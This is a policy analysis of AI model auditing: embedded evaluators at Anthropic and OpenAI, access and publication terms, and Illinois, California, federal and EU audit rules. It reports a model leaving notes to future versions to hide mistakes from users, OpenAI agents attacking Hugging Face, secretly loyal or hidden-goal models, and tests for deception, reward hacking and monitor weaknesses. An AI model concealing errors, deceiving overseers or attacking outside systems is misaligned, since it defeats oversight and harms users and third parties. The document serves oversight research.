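Governments have good reason to look for some hidden faults in AI models but not others. In an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman consider models with a "secret loyalty", which someone has trained to advance a particular person's or organisation's interests whenever they get the chance. American officials would want to know if a model they used was secretly loyal to its developer or to China, but they would have no such reason to look for loyalty to the president or to their own agency.

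The executive branch could also use its power to award contracts, control chip exports and bring competition cases to obtain a model loyal to it. A developer hoping for faster approval could even bias its model without being asked. The model could then slant the memos and research summaries of thousands of officials.

Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own technical team, with a legal right to test the models that government uses. The team would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public. They suggest that, until then, independent researchers test the commercial versions, which many officials also use.

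They offer no evidence that any model has such a loyalty, and a congressional team would also answer to politicians. It would help mainly because those politicians' interests often differ from the president's. The interim plan is weaker. Dillingham and colleagues cite an experiment in which auditors tried to find a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. Teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, but the team that could only ask it questions failed. Researchers testing a commercial chatbot would have the same limited access as the team that failed.

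### Choosing between public and private auditors

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues looked for a general rule about which audits a government should do itself. They compared nine auditing systems, mostly American, in industries such as aviation, medical software and finance. They see a trade-off between independence and efficiency. A public body doesn't need to please a client, but it hires slowly and can't easily expand when demand rises. Private auditors are more flexible but may be lenient to keep their clients.

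Their method has three steps. A government first asks how critical the audit is, which depends on how severe and uncertain the risks are, how hard the company's claims are to check, and how sensitive the information is. It then asks who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently, given the number of audits needed. Finally, it picks the type of auditor that fits both answers.

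Cybersecurity at American nuclear power plants is a clear case for public auditors. An attack could be catastrophic, and the details of a plant's defences are too sensitive to share widely. The industry is also concentrated enough for public inspectors to cover despite their limited capacity. Its score on the Herfindahl index, a measure of market concentration, is 1,500, the same as for about seven companies of equal size. The inspectors judge the audits themselves and gather the evidence along with plant staff. Radio devices, by contrast, are numerous, varied and fairly harmless, so private parties do most of the checking.

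Stein and colleagues describe who audits each industry but don't assess whether the audits work, and some of their measures are crude. For instance, they gauge public concern by counting news search results. They also rate public bodies as highly independent on the assumption that the public scrutinises them, which fails if a body can't publish its findings.

### Which tasks suit a public body?

By this method, governments should be directly involved in tests for the most dangerous abilities, especially tests that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors could do most of the rest under public supervision. The conflicts described above suggest two exceptions:

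| Task | Most suitable evaluator | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for help with weapons or serious hacking | Public body | Needs classified knowledge, and the results are dangerous to share |
| Accrediting private auditors and repeating some of their tests | Public body | Doesn't compete with them for clients |
| Standard benchmarks, and audits of a company's procedures | Private auditors under public oversight | Many audits, with less sensitive information |
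| Comparing domestic models with foreign ones | Institutes from several countries together | Each government may favour its own industry |
| Looking for loyalty to the government | A body outside the executive | The executive has no reason to find it |

Stein and colleagues estimated that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public auditing staff, based on the much smaller AI industry of 2024. UK AISI has over 100 technical staff, and CAISI has less than a third of UK AISI's total workforce. The proposed US AI Security and Innovation Act would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and write its role into law, which would make CAISI harder for a hostile administration to close. To protect its findings as well, Congress would need to give CAISI the right to publish at least a summary of them without White House approval.

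## What changes when evaluators work inside the company?

Outside evaluators from nonprofits, businesses and governments usually test a nearly finished model shortly before its release. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for weeks or months, with access to some internal systems, and can study how the company trains a model and how staff use it before its release. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* explains that tests at the end of development can miss a model that begins to scheme during training, or one that causes harm while only staff are using it.

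According to TecnoAndroid, many safety researchers, including some at Apollo, believe permanent observers could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. This is hard to assess because OpenAI's own staff were already there and didn't prevent it. Outsiders might have asked different questions, but they would also have needed to be watching the relevant test while it ran.

A company also has new ways to influence evaluators who work inside it. They use its desks and laptops, need its permission to open files, and eat lunch with the people they are evaluating.

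### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Anthropic compares its programme with bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. A resident examiner can follow a problem for months and question staff in person, which is impossible on a one-week visit. Regulators rotate examiners between banks and restrict the jobs they can take afterwards to stop them from growing too close to a bank. In the United States, a senior examiner who has recently been responsible for a bank can't take a paid job there for a year after leaving the regulator.

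The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, normally at least two per site. Its rules require plants to give them office space and the same immediate access that regular employees have. The commission normally moves resident inspectors to another site within seven years, and it also sends specialists from its regional offices, who bring a fresh perspective. The drawback of moving inspectors is that each new one has to learn how the plant works.

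Evaluators inside AI companies work on site and have access, as inspectors at banks and nuclear plants do, but they lack the inspectors' legal power. A bank or nuclear plant can't refuse its inspectors or make them leave. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to let evaluators in, and no regulator would stop them from ending the arrangement.

### The September pledges and the Forum's letter

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In it, he proposed bringing outside evaluators into the companies and giving them the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same, and promised evaluators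 "employee-like access". A few days later, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence", according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express.

Neither promise said what an evaluator could open, whom it could interview or what the company could remove from a report. On September 18, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with five minimum conditions:

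1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings.
2. **Several viewpoints.** Each company admits more than one organisation, with expertise in different risks, and lets them explain where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
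3. **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms. They can also speak directly to the company's board. The company can redact only to protect critical interests such as trade secrets, privacy and security, and only within a time limit.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** A company can't punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example by suing them, and their funding is secure enough to survive its displeasure.
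5. **Access.** Evaluators see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments would see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other outsiders, and can talk to relevant staff one to one.

More than 200 researchers had signed by mid-October, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. Some signatories, such as Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, work for evaluators that could gain from more embedded work. But these conditions would make that work harder to get, because a company could reject the conditions and hire a less demanding evaluator.

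The letter mostly tries to stop the company from interfering. It asks evaluators to reduce their conflicts, but it doesn't specifically require them to rotate staff or wait before taking a job at the company. Bank and nuclear regulators use these two rules as their main protections against inspectors becoming too sympathetic to the companies they inspect. The Forum says its list isn't complete, so it could add both.

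### The negotiations over publication

In private, the companies first offered less than they had publicly promised. In October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to The Indian Express, both companies still wanted strict editorial control on October 5, less than a month after Amodei's essay. By October 8, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

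The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One of Reuters' sources said the two sides had discussed letting company employees observe the embedded teams, and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time. Observers might prevent leaks, but an engineer would probably be less candid about a skipped test with a colleague watching. Limiting evaluators to one company at a time would also protect its secrets, but it might make them more attached to that company. Bank regulators rotate their examiners to prevent that kind of attachment.

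Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. The company said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

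OpenAI had gone further than redaction in June, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal team required "review and approval" of METR's public post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers knew that OpenAI could have blocked it. If OpenAI's new contracts match its October statement, they improve on at least this earlier one.

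### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic published its plan on October 15, a few days after Reuters reported on the negotiations. It is developing three tiers of access, which CNA, carrying another Reuters story, describes as follows:

| Tier | What evaluators can see | Whether they need approval to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Yes |
| Second | More information | No, but Anthropic can redact, and evaluators can object in public |
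| Third | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator known to be in the top tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with alignment colleagues, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that they can share almost anything outside those categories.

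Anthropic can't veto METR's reports on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing what Anthropic removed. This right is useful because frequent complaints would embarrass the company. But METR needs Anthropic's goodwill to stay inside the company, and it contested few redactions in its earlier Frontier Risk Report for a similar reason.

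SecureBio, which is in the first tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. That prospect could encourage SecureBio to work carefully, or to avoid annoying Anthropic. If Anthropic refused to let SecureBio publish an unfavourable finding, that would be hard to reconcile with SecureBio's published principles, which bar developers from hiding such findings.

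Anthropic is also in talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the company's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors may see "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task.

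Apollo will study whether models covertly work against their developers, a concern that OpenAI's own research supports. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that told future versions of itself to hide mistakes from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo will check four claims: that training didn't reward such behaviour, that strong tests don't provoke it, that it hasn't happened while OpenAI's staff used the models, and that people could detect it from a model's written reasoning.

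METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also tentatively agreed on a test of the company's monitors, the systems that watch AI agents for misconduct. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to earn its reward.

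The next table compares the three arrangements with the most detailed published terms. Transluce's terms come from its own page, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Many of Apollo's come from its statement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). A dash means that published accounts of the agreement don't mention the term.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
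|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | None, but free use of models | — | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Duration | — | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about models that subvert controls | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff chosen by OpenAI, though Apollo can suggest names | Researchers approved by OpenAI |
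| Internal messages | — | No access to Slack | No access to Slack |
| Approval of evaluators | — | — | OpenAI approves each one |
| Redaction | Narrow categories | Confidential information, including evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say | A report on released models only |
| Disputes | METR can question redactions in public | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Company executives, then a board committee |

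None of these accounts mentions a cooling-off period for evaluators who later want to work for the company. The omission is serious because a METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during METR's recent assessment of the company.

Apollo's most unusual restriction is that it can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report it. If it can't access the logs, it has to ask OpenAI for a statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can only report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it gives the company the most control over the claims that are hardest to check.

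Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. A similar restriction would have kept some results of METR's November assessment of Anthropic out of the public report. Anthropic's published report on its Haiku 5.5 model had estimated that AI progress at the company was 1.7 times as fast as before, while METR estimated about 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released.

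OpenAI agreed to some useful safeguards for Transluce. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report, and Transluce can take complaints to the committee directly. The committee isn't an outside body, but its members may be more willing than a product manager to act on bad news. Transluce will also publish which additional access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

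### Accenture and Goodfire

Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's planned work includes evaluating models, adversarial testing and checking whether models behave as intended. When Reuters reported on the negotiations in October, the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report".

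Readers have more reason to question Faculty's independence than METR's. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and Accenture promotes Anthropic's products to other businesses. Anthropic also said that its other evaluator partners had more limited publication rights than METR. Faculty could therefore have stronger reasons to be lenient and less freedom to publish a harsh finding.

Accenture could reduce the problem by keeping Faculty's evaluators separate from the people who sell Anthropic's tools and making sure that sales never affect the evaluators' pay. But the same senior managers would still be responsible for both businesses. A stricter remedy would be for Accenture to give up one of the two roles, which the Forum's first condition implies.

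Goodfire's role at OpenAI is closer to a specialist contractor's. It works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and will use its software to monitor training runs and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. OpenAI says this work is mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this looks a lot like contract work but is glad OpenAI is getting the help.

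OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz describes. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, or at least had other plans. But if OpenAI might make another offer, Goodfire's owners would have a large financial reason to stay on good terms with it.

These conflicts matter less if OpenAI uses Goodfire's work to fix its models than if it cites the work as proof that the models are safe. A company can learn a lot from an adviser who wants to please it, as long as both want the model to work properly. But OpenAI announced Goodfire together with three organisations whose main job is to check its claims, and many readers won't notice that Goodfire's role is different.

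### Is this "employee-like access"?

Critics of OpenAI's programme said it was much more limited than what Altman promised in September. Transluce agrees and says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

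Von Arx also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. A formal report may record that a model passed a safety test, while the messages could show that an engineer thought the test was broken. Messages also contain jokes, private matters and half-formed ideas, so a company has some reason to restrict access to them. It could let evaluators read only the channels about safety and training.

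Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Mowshowitz made a similar criticism, noting that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's earlier, stronger commitment. He still thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners for valuable work that nobody had forced it to commission.

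OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally.

The reply is partly right, since AEF-1 wasn't written specifically for evaluators inside a company and the Forum's letter asks for further work on standards. But the letter had proposed a fairly clear standard of access two months earlier, and Anthropic had already given METR something close to it. OpenAI also knew that METR wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. In a footnote, it acknowledged that METR's scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October, as Mother Jones reported.

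METR negotiated terms with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its ability to protect secrets can't explain why Anthropic gave it broader access. OpenAI might have had other reasons for granting less, such as different internal systems or fear of another leak after a news report on the design of its Astra model. A customer who knows only that both companies have "embedded evaluators" could easily assume that they face similar scrutiny.

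### Why evaluators accept the limits

Apollo wants the same access as an employee, including records a developer might prefer to hide. John Steidley of Palisade Research told TecnoAndroid's source that such access matters because, without training data, an evaluator can't tell whether a company has trained a model specifically to pass a test for resistance to being shut down. OpenAI will give Apollo only the data relevant to subversion. It can withhold some of that data for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the data is unfavourable.

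According to TecnoAndroid, Apollo accepted these limits because OpenAI let it explain them publicly, which Apollo considered essential. Transluce made a similar agreement. Both describe their pilots as a first step, and Transluce plans a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027.

Evaluators can reasonably accept restricted access, because even narrow access lets them see training data and internal tests that no outsider could get. If Apollo had refused, the public would have received neither the report nor the list of restrictions. Readers who know that OpenAI chose the interviewees can give less weight to a claim that employees had no concerns.

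However, publishing the limits doesn't help people who read only the headline. The company can say from the first day that evaluators are inside, while the caveats appear in a report months later. The planned follow-up also gives Transluce reason to hope, again, that it will be invited back. OpenAI hasn't finalised the details of the follow-up, so a harsh first report could lead to narrower access for the second. Transluce could ask OpenAI to commit to the follow-up's terms before delivering the first report.

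### What can six people examine?

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners with rotating staff. METR's six people might spend most of their time keeping up with internal reports, and anything they didn't reach would go unreviewed. Krell still preferred the arrangement to having no one inside.

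A rough calculation supports his concern. Six people working for four months, or about 85 working days, have 510 person-days between them. That is about 28 times the 18 person-days that three investigators had at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, when they had to rely on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 records. Suppose that each of the six carefully reads ten records of AI agents' work every day and does nothing else. Together they would read 5,100. If one record in 10,000 shows a model deliberately hiding its behaviour, and they choose the records at random, the chance that they find at least one is:

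1 − 0.9999^5,100 ≈ 0.40, or 40%

If one record in 1,000 shows such behaviour, the chance rises to over 99%. A small team could therefore find a common problem by reading records at random, but would often miss a rare one.

The developer's monitors can improve these odds by picking out suspicious records, as long as they work, so it makes sense for a small team to test them first. According to METR's list of updates, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found new weaknesses. These exercises show that one or two people with the right access can learn something important when the question is narrow, but they don't show that the rest of either company's safety work is sound.

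METR's broader programme at Anthropic is harder to judge so far. By November 23, METR's list included reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but no report from the six-person team. Transluce's pilot wasn't due to start until early December, and Apollo hadn't announced when its work would begin.

### Better information or capture?

METR's November study of the pace of AI development at Anthropic is the best available example of what deep access can reveal, although Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said it was separate from the embedded programme. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but warned that this figure was very uncertain.

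The access seems to have changed some evaluators' minds. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. METR also said its understanding of what might slow progress changed several times during the 11-week study. Evaluators with only a week might have published whichever view they held at the end of it.

Some evidence suggests that METR's team did not simply adopt the outlook of the people around them. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees had put little thought into them and because faster individual work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. A team that had come to share the employees' enthusiasm would probably have given the polls more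 weight.

This is only one example, and Anthropic may not have minded the finding. The company was preparing to go public, and some investors would be pleased to learn that its models were improving twice as fast. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A report that Anthropic had broken its own safety policy would be a better test of METR's independence.

Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, according to Infobae, and METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than it would like.

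A simple example shows how much capture would cancel out the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outside evaluator finds 30% of a developer's serious faults and reports all of them, while an embedded evaluator finds 70% but leaves out some because it has grown too close to the company. The public would still learn of more faults from the embedded evaluator unless it left out more than:

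1 − 0.30/0.70 ≈ 0.57, or 57%

By this measure, embedding evaluators is worthwhile even with a fairly serious loss of independence. The developer could also fix faults that never reached the public report. But the calculation gives every fault equal weight, and a captured evaluator would be most tempted to leave out the worst ones. It also ignores that readers may trust an evaluator with employee-like access much more than one who had a week with a finished model, so a falsely reassuring report could do more harm.

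Evaluators can reduce this risk without giving up their access. METR could move staff off Anthropic after a fixed period and bar them from taking a job there for a year, as banking law does with senior examiners. It could also ask a colleague who has never worked at Anthropic to read the evidence before publication and look for conclusions that seem too favorable. Anthropic would have to give that colleague access to the unredacted draft. That would increase the risk of a leak, but Anthropic already trusts six other people with its secrets.

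## What does the law require of AI auditors?

Illinois is the first American state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor, starting in 2028. California has written rules for AI auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one, and Congress is considering a bill that would go further than either state. All of these measures let the audited company choose and pay its auditor. So does the European Union's Digital Services Act, an older law on online platforms.

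| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Federal FRONTIER Act (a bill) | EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an outside audit compulsory? | Yes, every year | No | Yes, every year, with extra checks on the largest developers | Yes, every year, for the largest platforms |
| Who chooses and pays? | Developer | Usually the audited company | Developer | Platform |
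| Banned ties | Financial interests in each other, and fees that depend on the result | Interests likely to impair independence, auditing one's own work, and job talks during the audit | As in Illinois for annual audits, with further rules to come for licensed verifiers | Related services for a year before and after, over ten years of audits in a row, and fees that depend on the result |
| What must the company publish? | A summary and redacted report within 30 days | Nothing from the audit | As in Illinois for annual audits | A redacted report within three months |
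| Who supervises the auditor? | No dedicated body | A state agency, or the accountancy board for accountants | The Commerce Department, for licensed verifiers | No dedicated body |
| Main penalty | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Removal of the auditor from the register | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to 6% of the platform's worldwide turnover |
| Start | January 2028 | Criteria due by January 2028, registration from January 2029 | Generally a year after it becomes law | 2023 |

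### Illinois's annual audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, covers developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using over 10^26 calculations. Each developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how the developer manages the risk of catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack. An outside auditor checks every year whether the developer complied with these and related duties.

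The audit mainly checks whether the developer followed its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to test any models or decide whether they are safe. The developer also sets the risk thresholds in that framework, so an auditor could accurately report that the developer had complied with a very weak one.

The Act bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other but doesn't define "financial interest." A narrow reading would cover shares but not Accenture's business of promoting Anthropic's tools, while a broader one might disqualify Accenture. The audit provision doesn't require developers to change auditors periodically or make an auditor's staff wait before joining the developer. Instead, it requires the audit report to name everyone who worked on the audit and describe any conflicts they had.

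Auditors gain a legal right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer can require them to read the material on its premises and can restrict their note-taking. The provision doesn't mention interviews, so auditors may have a stronger claim to read a manager's report than to speak to an engineer whose warning the manager ignored.

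The developer, not the auditor, publishes the results. It can redact trade secrets and security information, but generally has to describe and justify what it removed. Officials have a right to see only the redacted report, so they would struggle to check whether a redaction hides an unfavourable finding. A separate provision bans materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its framework. This might deter developers from exaggerating an audit in a press release, as critics accused HireVue of doing in 2021.

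The penalties are small for companies of this size. Carahsoft, a technology distributor, lists a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue. If an audit cost $2 million, the first penalty would cost less than the audit, although the developer would also face bad publicity and a higher penalty the next time.

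Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the law. Rewind 93.5, a local radio station, reported that legislators amended it to address concerns from Anthropic, Republican senators, a state agency and others. The amendments clarified who could be an auditor, what the audit should cover and how to protect confidential information. Legislators also postponed the effective date from 2027 to 2028. Companies can point out unworkable rules, but in this case a developer also helped settle the terms of its own audits.

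### Does New York require an audit?

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but lawyers who compared it with the Illinois law don't list an audit among its requirements. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois goes "a significant step further" than New York and California by requiring an audit. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) found the three laws very similar apart from Illinois's audit provisions.

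PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* instead reports, citing the Associated Press, that New York requires a single independent audit once a developer becomes large enough for the law to apply. The law firms' comparisons are the better evidence because they agree with each other and were written to explain how the statutes differ.

### California's rules for auditors

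California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. AB 1405 requires a state agency to create a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). After that, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered" audit, which examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

The law would probably cover an audit of whether a developer followed its safety framework, because California already requires large developers to have and follow one. It might not cover a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen, so much of SecureBio's and METR's work could be left uncovered.

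Registered auditors will have to follow several rules on independence:

- They can't audit a company if they have a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. A reasonable audit fee doesn't count as one by itself.
- They can't evaluate their own work, such as a safeguard they designed.
- Nobody conducting an audit can seek, negotiate or accept a job with the audited company while the audit is going on.
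- People who had a major role in the subject of the audit as the company's employees can't work on it for 12 months.

The third rule addresses the gap in AEF-1's checklist that METR's recent assessment of Anthropic exposed. If that assessment had been a covered audit, the evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic would have had to end the talks or leave the team. But legislators dropped an earlier draft's 12-month ban on auditors joining a company after auditing it, so an auditor who hopes for a job there can ask for one the day after the audit ends.

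Licensed accountants are exempt from the independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. The accountancy board, not the AI agency, would investigate complaints against them. This saves accounting firms from complying with two sets of rules, but an accountant and a computer scientist doing the same audit could face different restrictions.

Anyone will be able to report misconduct to the agency, and auditors can't punish employees who do so. The agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general, after giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest its removal. The auditor must describe any important gaps in its access in its report to the company, but AB 1405 doesn't require the company to publish the report.

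The other law, SB 813, concerns independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Its text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the same agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for designating them. An IVO may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses if the amount doesn't depend on the result. Each IVO must report yearly on its methods and any relevant changes to its funding. The law expressly doesn't require developers to hire one.

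Under an earlier version of California's SB 813, courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if its model was certified when it caused harm, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Legislators removed this presumption, which was the main reward that version offered developers. Under the final law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in such a case. Developers therefore have less reason to shop for an easy certificate, but also less reason to get one at all. The Senate passed an earlier version 31 to 7 and the final one 39 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

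California may still require more. Jefferson Public Radio reported that Newsom had asked a group of experts to advise him in November 2026 on whether the state should make leading developers admit embedded evaluators and whether it should define an adequate AI audit. Neither of the September laws requires embedding, so mandating it would probably take new legislation.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act*, introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026 by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would create two levels of checking. A developer would need an annual audit if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The bill's audit provision copies much of Illinois's wording but adds a right of access to staff and systems.

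A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate, which the annual audit doesn't cover. At least every six months, it would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so officials would not depend on the developer to pass on bad news.

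The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. This leaves the IVO a lot of discretion. Suppose that a model's benefits are worth $500 million a year and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. The model would pass if the IVO thought the annual chance of a catastrophe was below:

$500 million / $100 billion = 0.5%

One IVO might honestly estimate the chance of a catastrophe at 0.2% and another at 1%, and there have been too few catastrophes to tell which is right. A developer that could guess these estimates in advance would know to hire the IVO with the lower one.

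The Commerce Department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer failed to make. This would give IVOs a reason to put their concerns in writing. It could also lead them to recommend every precaution they can think of, which would make it harder for developers to tell which ones matter.

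King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports licensing because it avoids writing technical standards into law while the models and the best ways of checking them keep changing. Fathom makes a similar argument. It has an interest in the outcome, since it promotes IVOs and, according to CNBC, helped draft the bill.

The bill leaves most conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Commerce Department, but it requires IVOs to be independent of the AI industry as a whole. This is broader than AEF-1, which doesn't expressly stop a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator. A strict regulator might exclude Accenture because it sells AI services, and might even question the free computing credits METR receives. But the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business, may not be that strict.

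Failing to arrange the annual audit could cost a developer up to $1 million per day. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* puts the maximum penalties for disobeying such an order at $10 million and ten years in prison.

BillTrack50, which tracks legislation, summarises the bill as overriding state laws that impose new duties on AI developers in areas including auditing. If Congress passed the bill before 2028, it might override Illinois's requirement before the first audit took place. California's register might be safer because it regulates auditors instead of developers.

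The bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote later that month, Jefferson Public Radio reported.

### Europe's code of practice for AI models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. The Act doesn't require an outside evaluator, but a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 calls for one. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

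Under the code's chapter on safety and security, a developer that signs must have qualified independent evaluators test its model in addition to its own staff. There are two exceptions:

- The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the full process.
- The developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days.

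The first exception saves developers from repeating expensive tests for a smaller or weaker model. The new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks. This should keep developers from avoiding outside testing through a series of small improvements, though they make the comparison themselves.

The second exception allows for the shortage of evaluators, but it could also reward a half-hearted search. A developer that offered four days of access and demanded control over publication might get no acceptable applicants. The code does require the developer to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and the Commission could ask to see the developer's terms.

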